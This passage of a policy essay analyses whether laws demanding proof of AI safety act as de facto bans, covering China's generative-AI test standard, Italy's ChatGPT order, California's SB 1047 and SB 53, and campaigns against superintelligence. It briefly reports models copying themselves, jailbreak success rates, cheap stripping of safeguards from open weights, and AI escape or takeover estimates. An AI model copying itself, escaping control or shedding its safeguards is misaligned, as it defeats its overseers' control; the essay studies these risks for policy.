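In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on November 1. It keeps the 31 risks, the 90 percent pass rate and the minimum sizes of the question sets. The pass rate applies to the model's output before any filtering. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but one of its purposes is to support registration and official testing.

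Both documents also require a new assessment after an important update. With samples of 1,000 questions or fewer, a company can repeat the whole test fairly quickly, which it could not do if it had to confirm very low failure rates.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These totals do not include applicants that failed or gave up. But the requirement is not a de facto ban on language models, since hundreds of services have met it.

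The 2024 document can still keep particular models out. It requires a company that builds its service on somebody else's model to use one that is already registered with the authorities. A chatbot based on an unregistered foreign model would violate this rule even if all its answers passed.

### What a 90 percent pass rate allows

A pass rate of 90 percent permits 100,000 violations per million answers, but the test questions deliberately target the risks, so ordinary use would produce far fewer. If one request in 1,000 resembles a test question and the model never fails on the others, the permitted rate is 100 violations per million requests, or 100 million a year for a service that handles a trillion requests annually.

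Providers also have to monitor their services and screen what users type, which should prevent some of these violations. The 2024 document calls for measures such as suspending service to a user who enters illegal or harmful information three times in a row or five times in a day.

The small sample makes the test even more lenient. A model that would pass on 89 percent of all possible questions has about a one-in-six chance of passing on at least 900 out of 1,000. The 2024 document does not limit how often a provider may draw a new sample, and the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is about half. A model with a true rate of 85 percent has less than a one-in-100,000 chance of passing on a single attempt, so the test is good at excluding models well below the threshold. But even a perfect score would give little assurance about rare failures, because by the rule of three, 1,000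 answers without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 3,000 per million.

The 90 percent threshold also combines all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. A set of 2,000 questions needs to include only 20 on reputation and 20 on honor, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 on defamation. A model that defamed someone in all of those answers would still pass if it made no more than 80 other mistakes. The test of refusals has a stricter limit of 95 percent, but it can leave out defamation because it must cover only discrimination and the group of risks that includes political offenses, violence and pornography. Under a behavioral red line against defamation, good answers on other subjects would not make up for these failures.

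The 2024 document also allows a provider to report that it does not meet a requirement, explain what it has tried and describe how it plans to comply. The report's conclusion is then that the service partly meets the requirements. At least three responsible people must sign the report, including the organization's legal representative, although one person may sign in two roles. The document does not specify whether the authorities should register such a service.

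Neither document includes a test for self-replication, the red line that Russell mentions most often. Under the 2024 document, providers should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but self-replication is not among the 31 risks in either version. Fudan University, where Xudong Pan and colleagues got models to copy themselves, helped draft both documents. So did Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, whose models have to pass the tests. Russell's remark that China may have the world's strictest AI regulation fits the range of subjects the rules cover better than it fits these failure rates.

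### Whether either duty worked as a ban

Italy's order kept ChatGPT off the market for 29 days. The ban would end once OpenAI met certain conditions, such as publishing a notice and adding an age question, which it could do whenever it chose. Inaccurate answers were also among the problems that had led to the order, but the authority let the service return without requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT accurate, which it had no sure way to do.

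If the authority had insisted on a guarantee of accuracy, it would have kept ChatGPT and every competing language model off the Italian market. That would have been unpopular, since about 1.8 million people in Italy were using ChatGPT each month in March 2023. The GDPR also allowed the authority to be lenient. It requires reasonable steps to correct errors, so the authority could accept OpenAI's efforts without openly abandoning the rule. A law that required proof of accuracy before release, with no mention of reasonable steps, would give a regulator less discretion.

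China's test is closer in form to what Russell wants, because the provider has to submit evidence and the authorities can refuse to register the service. The required pass rate is low enough for language models to reach, so the test does not amount to a ban.

Suppose China kept the same procedure but tolerated only one violation per million test questions. A provider would then need about three million answers without a violation. Probably no current general chatbot could pass if the questions were as hard as the attacks in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Those attacks succeeded about 3,000 times per million even against the most resistant model. Changing only the threshold would therefore turn China's test into a de facto ban.

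### Neither country demanded proof

A supporter of Russell's proposal could reply that neither case tests it, because neither country asked for anything close to the high-confidence demonstration that Russell wants. The Italian authority acted after ChatGPT's release and never required OpenAI to show in advance that the model would not defame anyone. Chinese providers may write their own test questions and grade the answers themselves, and the pass rate allows one failure in ten. On this view, the two cases show only that weak requirements allow language models, which Russell has no reason to dispute.

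This reply is correct about the standard of evidence, but the cases are still relevant to how a stricter law might work. Chinese law treats incitement to subvert state power as a serious crime, and the government could have set a separate, much stricter limit for it. Instead, it counts an answer containing such incitement as one of the 100 failures allowed in a sample of 1,000, and relies on filters, monitoring and penalties for the rest. Other governments might make a similar compromise once they learned that no available model could meet an absolute rule.

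Regulators would have less reason to compromise on self-copying or breaking into computers, where a correction form like OpenAI's would come too late. A regulator could therefore tolerate some invented biographies but no unauthorized copies of a model without being inconsistent.

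## California's SB 1047 and the charge of a de facto ban

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a large AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It came closer than Italy or China to blocking models because of their risk. Opponents said that no developer could do what the bill required, and that it would end the open release of advanced models without explicitly banning it. Legislators had rewritten the bill's central duty several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the charge of a de facto ban fits some drafts much better than others.

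State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its final version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included equally severe harm by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person would commit a serious crime by doing the same thing. That clause is close to a behavioral red line because it concerns what the system itself does, while the clause on weapons mostly concerns what people do with it.

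### From ruling out a danger to taking care

The California Legislature's April 8 draft of SB 1047 required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination." That meant it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made one of the listed harms much easier to cause, even if the capability appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

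For the developer of an opaque model, this meant arguing, before the model existed, that it would be unable to do certain things. Alternatively, a model qualified under the draft if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that had already qualified. A developer can make this comparison without understanding how either model works, but it doesn't help a developer who hopes to build the best model yet, which is the usual reason for spending so much on training.

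A developer that could not make the determination could still release its model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, test the model's abilities and put reasonable safeguards in place. It had to hold the model back only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. On April 16 the California Legislature made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption." The new name was more accurate because a developer that could rule out dangerous abilities was exempt from most of the other duties.

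The California Legislature's June 5 draft softened the requirement to "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, which it defined as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Auditors use the same phrase for the high but not absolute confidence they need before approving a company's accounts. They can reach that confidence by checking a sample because they know how the accounts are supposed to add up, but nobody has a comparable understanding of a language model.

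The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed removing the exemption. By July, the bill would have required every covered developer to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company with an opaque model would have had to present something like a safety case, combining test results with safeguards and monitoring, without knowing how much evidence would satisfy a court.

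In August legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," which moved the duty from the model to the developer's conduct. To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would look at the quality of its protocol, whether it followed that protocol, how it investigated the risks and how its practices compared with those of companies with similar models. A developer is not careless merely because it can't predict what its models will do, if no other company can either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, since courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

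The bill's final text still prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. But a developer did not need permission to release a model, and its first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release. To stop a release, the state's attorney general would have had to go to court and show that the risk was unreasonable.

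Suppose nobody can tell whether a model's chance of enabling a $500 million cyberattack is one in ten or one in a million. Russell's duty of proof would keep the model off the market because the developer has not shown that the risk is low, whereas the final version of SB 1047 would leave it on the market because the attorney general has not shown that the risk is high.

### "Practically impossible"

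Many opponents described the bill as much stricter than it was. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the machine-learning pioneer Andrew Ng objected to making developers potentially liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. He wrote that it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that no one would. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every bomb, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

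Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Fortune* that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model." The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. Meta accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

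No version of the bill required a guarantee or a prediction of every use. The coalition was criticizing the limited duty exemption, which developers did not have to claim. Brookings points out that a group of Caltech researchers called the required confidence "virtually impossible" while the bill's text explicitly said that such confidence did not mean certainty.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made a stronger complaint. It pointed out that the draft explained what "reasonable assurance" did not mean but not what it did mean. A company that cannot tell how much evidence is enough may decide not to release a model that a court would have allowed. The firm also said that executives could face criminal charges for leaving some terrible possibility out of a risk statement signed under penalty of perjury. That threat was smaller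 than it sounded, because perjury requires a person to knowingly make a false statement. An executive who honestly reported that nobody knew how likely a model was to help an attacker would not have committed perjury. The final bill dropped the penalty of perjury.

House Science Committee Democrats opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the tests and standards the bill relied on were too undeveloped to justify such a restrictive law. Their reasoning is close to step 3 of Russell's argument, but he concludes that companies should wait until they know how to make their systems safe, whereas these Democrats concluded that legislators should wait until somebody knows how to check whether the systems are safe.

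OpenAI opposed the bill on other grounds, arguing that national security risks were a matter for the federal government (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Senator Scott Wiener noted that the company had not criticized a single provision (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). OpenAI's opposition is therefore little evidence that developers could not comply.

In another letter, Democrats on the House Science Committee warned that companies might keep their models out of California, as Meta had done with some advanced models in Europe. OpenAI had likewise blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. A state's requirement can work as a local ban if leaving the state costs companies less than complying. But leaving California would cost much more than leaving most markets, and the bill covered developers doing business there wherever they were headquartered.

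### Why Russell supported a bill without proof

Wiener called his proposal a "light touch, basic safety bill," according to Fortune (2024). In August, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig defended it in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation." They stressed that the bill required no license or government permission, that companies would assess their own risks, and that developers would not be automatically liable for a catastrophe.

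Russell's own proposal would require some of what the letter praised the bill for leaving out, most importantly approval before release. The two positions are compatible, since the letter called the bill a "first step." But opponents feared that SB 1047 would lead to stricter rules, and at least one of its supporters did want them.

Anthropic had more influence on the text. In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly that the state could sue a company over whether its tests provided reasonable assurance, even before any harm had occurred. Anthropic considered this too early because safety practices were still "the subject of original scientific research." Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities.

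Anthropic wanted the state to require every developer of a large model to publish a safety plan, but to let each developer decide what its plan contained. The state could punish companies for lying about their plans or failing to carry them out. If a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to people who doubted the risk of catastrophe, since they could choose not to take precautions "at their own peril." However, much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in that choice.

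Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. In the final bill, the main penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Russell had proposed 10 percent of a company's annual revenue.

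The bill let the attorney general seek a court order without showing harm or an imminent threat. Its text therefore does not support Brookings's conclusion that the attorney general could now sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Anthropic (2024) complained about this power in an August 21 letter to Newsom, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, listed court orders as the remedy when a careless developer had not yet caused harm. The prohibition on risky releases could therefore have worked in advance, but only if the state won in court.

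In the same letter, Anthropic described the burden of compliance as "feasible" and thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Because Anthropic would have had to comply, its assessment is strong evidence that the final version was not a de facto ban on language models. It is weaker evidence about open models, because Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models on servers it controls.

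### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, lets anyone run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or stop users from removing safeguards. According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards of the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Safeguards are poor evidence for the safety of an open-weight model, so its developer has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody could restore or add it cheaply.

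The April 8 draft made this especially difficult. A developer that had not ruled out hazardous capabilities had to be able to shut down all copies of its model on computers in the possession of "a person," which included any individual or company and, read literally, covered strangers' computers. Brookings says earlier versions had clearly limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but this draft contains no such limit. No developer could have met that duty after publishing the weights of a powerful model, so the charge of a de facto ban was accurate for open-weight models with possible hazardous capabilities.

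The June 5 draft limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models that users had received under a standard, non-negotiated license, as is normal for open-source software. In August Li still warned that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community." Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty no longer applied to open models once they had left the developer's control. Li's reading had some basis, because by then the draft limited the duty for modified copies but referred to "a covered model" without saying who controlled it. The final version removed this ambiguity. Her fear fits Russell's 2023 proposal to the Senate better, because he wanted every copy of an open model to contain code for shutting it down.

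Modified copies were the more lasting problem. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained in July 2024 that Meta might have to vouch for versions of its models that strangers had altered, and might be able to comply only by withholding the weights. The effect would not have been immediate, because Meta's largest model at the time had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The coalition published by R Street accordingly called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier."

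Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, "My goal is not to shut down open source." A supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that developers could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. This implies that a model with those capabilities could not be open. Mowshowitz accepted this, telling Understanding AI that if the bill stopped some developers, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." On this point, the two sides disagreed more about whether the bill's effects would be good than about what those effects would be.

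Understanding AI compared such a model to a truck, which a terrorist can turn into a bomb. No truck maker could certify that this will never happen, but banning trucks would be absurd. Anthropic's answer to such analogies was that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, and so has a duty that the laptop maker does not. This argument works for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it is much weaker for published weights because, as Ng pointed out, developers know of no defense against users who retrain a model to remove its refusals.

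Under the final bill, anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the resulting model. The rules for less extensive changes were unclear. The definition of a retrained copy covered only retraining that cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading it excluded copies retrained for $2.50. But the original developer's protocol still had to address the removal of safeguards, and a court could have asked whether publishing the weights was reasonable when safeguards were so easy to remove. It is also uncertain whether a court would have weighed a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws before criminals did, against its risks.

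The table applies each draft to a model whose developer cannot rule out a hazardous capability.

| Draft (2024) | Main standard | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Reasonably exclude the capability, or adopt safeguards | Release possible with safeguards | De facto ban |
| June 5 | Give reasonable assurance that it is absent, or adopt safeguards | Release possible with safeguards | Probably a de facto ban |
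| July | Give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Release possible with safeguards | Possibly a de facto ban |
| Final | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Release possible with safeguards | Depends on the risk a court finds |

A duty to prove that models respect red lines would be even harder on open-weight models. Suppose a developer proves that its model never copies itself, and a user then retrains the model until it does. If the law holds the original developer responsible, nobody can legally publish the weights of a model that can copy itself or be retrained to do so. In 2025, Pan and colleagues got some small open models to copy themselves, so this rule would bar far more than frontier models. If the law instead holds the user responsible, the original developer might be able to comply, but the red line would not stop anyone who modifies a model in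 secret.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29 because he objected to its scope, not because compliance was impossible. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill should have considered where people use a model and what decisions it affects, instead of applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

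Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His veto of SB 1047 therefore did not mean he agreed that the bill was a ban.

Behavioral red lines would avoid his complaint about size because they also apply to small models, but his complaint about basic functions would apply more strongly. A developer would need the same proof against self-copying for a model that sorts a shop's emails as for one that runs a company's computers, unless the law accepted simple evidence for simple products. A sensible law could do so, since it is easy to prove that a program cannot copy itself if all it can do is put an email into one of five folders.

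### Disclosure without a bar on release

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop its approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their working group later recommended a policy of "trust but verify." Scott Wiener followed that recommendation in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to Wiener's office, SB 53 turned leading companies' existing voluntary commitments into legal duties.

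*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill because it relied on disclosure rather than what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The idea of care survives only in the introductory findings, where the Legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care."

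SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not prohibit release on grounds of risk. If a company's plan commits it to withholding a model that fails a certain test, releasing the model anyway would break the law. But the company chooses the test and can revise the plan. A developer that admits it cannot predict its model's behavior can still comply, whether or not it publishes the weights.

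New York took a similar path with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents but removed the prohibition.

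The federal government opposes even these milder laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 1047 included a clause under which any conflicting federal law would prevail. If a state required developers to prove that their models stay within red lines, that requirement would be open to the same challenge, and companies would have much more reason to support the challenge.

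### What a stricter duty would face

SB 1047 did not require guarantees, though opponents attacked it as if it did. Russell's proposal would require them, at least for the acts on its list. Lawmakers could not answer the objection by pointing to a clause that disclaims certainty, because the law would aim for near-certainty. A legislature that gave up "reasonable assurance" would also be unlikely to require formal proof from the same companies.

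Some of the objections to SB 1047 would not apply to red lines. Ng and Li objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what other people do with a model, whereas a red line against self-copying or intrusion concerns what the system does. Companies might not know how to prove compliance, but they would have less to fear from vagueness, because such a red line is much easier to define than an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe.

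Anthropic objected to the timing. In August 2024 it expected stricter rules to make more sense once good practices were established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. It also warned that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. The misuse forecast has held up better, since OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities as critical by September 2026.

Legislatures in both California and New York passed bills that prohibited releasing a model when doing so posed an unreasonable risk, and the prohibitions failed only when the bills reached the governors. But neither bill would have required a developer to prove anything to a regulator before selling its model. Under both, uncertainty about how dangerous a model was would usually have favored the developer, whereas a duty of proof would make that uncertainty count against the developer.

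## Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe

SB 1047's opponents argued mostly about what the bill would do. Critics also question the motives of people who ask for proof of safety. They say these people know that nobody can supply the proof and ask for it because it sounds more reasonable than asking governments to stop AI. Since 2025, several campaigns have tried to block superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at most or all mental tasks. Some of the campaigners openly want a halt, so the accusation matters only for those who say they want a safety standard.

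### Open calls for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want to outlaw some research as well as large training runs. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, argues that better algorithms could one day let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and that governments could then no longer stop them by controlling specialized chips.

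In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids new training runs of more than 10^24 operations. That limit is one-hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

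The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to align superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue goals that people would endorse. Companies could not earn an exemption by passing a safety test, because Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body." People could keep using existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, but nobody could train another like it, because its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, more than the halt would allow.

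The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters. Some endorsements are milder than the campaign's position. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote that "Control must come first," which is a condition rather than a permanent objection.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that "Defendants must be stopped." The nonprofits argue that the companies do not fully understand their "black boxes" and so cannot protect the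 public from them.

That reasoning is close to step 3 of Russell's argument, but Russell would still let a developer who could supply proof proceed. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and mentions no test that would let the companies start again. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their complaint, including developing superintelligence at all and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled by November 13.

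Some states have instead asked courts to impose conditions on AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI would have to establish which values and whose, so an order worded that way would probably work as a ban on self-improving models. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls "third-party guardrails." OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting outside overseers, without proving anything about a model.

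### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in."

The signatories disagreed on whether this was a ban. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that "experts want to ban it." Both descriptions fit the text, which prohibits a technology by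 name but also allows for the prohibition to end.

Russell repeated his view in January 2026, when an interviewer asked about a letter calling for a stop to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people in every respect). He said the letter was not meant to demand a ban. The interviewer dated the letter to December, but Russell almost certainly meant the October statement, because he went on to describe its two conditions.

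Neither condition is a duty of proof, because a developer cannot meet either of them alone. Even if a company had a computer-checked proof that its system would never copy itself or break into another computer, scientists could dispute the proof's assumptions, and the public could refuse for fear of losing jobs. Scientists could also reach a consensus without any formal proof, as doctors have about the safety of anesthetics.

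The statement also covers development, whereas Russell's red lines apply to release. A company that had to prove compliance before release could still build a dangerous model and study it in its own laboratory. This gives researchers more freedom, but the red lines would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models.

Some signatories would probably oppose superintelligence even if it were safe. The actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" for it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it "completely unnecessary." Bengio, by contrast, described a route to it through systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people." Tegmark later said that people as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried about workers who would depend on handouts. A proof about self-copying would not address that worry. Critics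 are right that part of this coalition wants more than safety, but those members said so publicly.

The institute also overstated its public support. Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5 percent of respondents to the institute's poll supported the current lack of regulation. But a person can want more regulation without wanting to stop the race. The more relevant figure is the 64 percent who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A summary quoted under plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) uses the phrase "until it is proven" instead, which is a different standard from scientific agreement.

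### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was closer to Russell's proposal. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, launched it in September 2025 in partnership with Russell's center, CHAI, and The Future Society, a policy group. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines with robust enforcement.

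An inspector can verify that a company has followed a testing procedure, or that it has not released a certain kind of system, even if no one has proved what the system will do. The organizers expected governments to license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations, and they suggested an international body modeled on the IAEA. Licensing could include a requirement to prove how a system will behave, but the call does not include one.

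One of its examples could still work as a ban, because it would prohibit developing AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorization. The organizers list this under behaviors, but the wording covers anything a system can do, even if it never does it. On a literal reading, the systems that Pan and colleagues got to copy themselves would already be illegal, even with a proof of good behavior. The organizers did not endorse any specific line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

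As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The organizers' timetable was more modest than their demand. They planned for states to endorse some red lines at a summit in India in February and for the UN to discuss them in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would start them. Even if every step had succeeded, a binding treaty would have come later.

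The organizers also decided not to center the call on extinction because they expected that most heads of state and organizations would then refuse to sign. This choice of emphasis is the nearest thing to a concealed motive in these campaigns, but the organizers explained it openly when readers asked.

### Tegmark and Ball on an "FDA for AI"

In November 2025 Tegmark defended the superintelligence statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark argued that a law could set safety standards, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, without defining or banning superintelligence. Under his proposal, a company would have to show that its system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the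 US government. A company that could not show this would be turned away until it could.

Under Tegmark's version, independent experts would weigh a system's harms against its benefits, as the FDA does when it approves drugs with known side effects. That is more lenient than a red line, which forbids an act however useful the system is.

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, which he said had harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact the FDA never approved the drug in that period, and nearly all of the victims, probably around 10,000, were in other countries. The true history suits his argument better, because the burden of proof protected Americans before anyone at the FDA knew that the drug caused malformations. A reviewer there held up the application because the evidence of safety was too thin.

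Ball told Wiblin, a podcast host, that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. His first objection to prohibiting it was that nobody can define it well enough for a statute. He expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics and was better than any human at legal reasoning and programming. Such a system might count as superintelligent, but Ball did not consider it inherently dangerous.

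The campaigners' own definitions support Ball's objection. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, Scher and colleagues' definition covers all cognitive tasks, and ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any company or nation. Ball's imaginary system might meet only the first definition. But his objection has little force against behavioral red lines, which forbid acts regardless of how intelligent a system is.

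When Tegmark turned to safety standards, Ball replied that regulators do not usually require companies to prove a negative. The FAA asks for positive statements about a plane's subsystems, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system as general as a language model.

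He is right about planes, but engineers have proved some negatives about software, such as that ACAS Xu networks never give certain advice. His account of the FAA also supports Russell's complaint that nobody can make comparable statements about the parts of a language model.

Ball's political argument is harder to answer. A regulator for such a general technology would need wide powers, and industries and workers threatened by AI would try to use those powers. He imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support the law, but he would not worry about the verdicts because he expected every justice to vote no. A panel of interest groups asked about jobs and the economy, however, might block the same model.

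Tegmark agreed that this could happen. A short list of red lines in the statute would limit the regulator's discretion, but lists can grow. Russell's already ranges from self-copying to defamation. The justices in Ball's imaginary court would stop a model only if they thought a takeover likely, so uncertain cases would favor release, as they would under the final version of SB 1047.

Ball also argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to learn whether it is safe. If a ban allowed only an approved group to do that work, the group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one. His worst fear was a tyranny in which a few people control the most powerful technology, and he thought licensing would make that more likely. This is a serious objection to prohibiting development, but it applies less to a requirement of proof before release, because anyone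 could still build and study a system.

He preferred to let standards develop from experience, with courts handling the first harms through liability. He conceded that liability does not work for the worst cases, because damages from a pandemic could far exceed what any company owns. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic similarly told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

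Tegmark and Ball gave very different estimates of the danger. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 percent if governments did not regulate it. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. Even Ball's figure would exceed the limit Russell suggested in January 2026, which was one in 100 million per year. Spread evenly over a century, Ball's figure is about one in a million per year, or 100 times that limit. The comparison is rough, because Ball was estimating the risk from AI as a whole and a regulator would judge one system at a time. But it shows that Russell's limit is so strict that a regulator who shared Ball's optimism might still have to refuse approval.

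Ball said he would be open to asking companies for guarantees about empirical evaluations of their models, depending on the details. Such a guarantee would be a statistical bound or part of a safety case, and some language models might meet it.

### Developers who ask for limits

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began to ask for limits themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. By December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was describing industry leaders as begging for someone to stop them.

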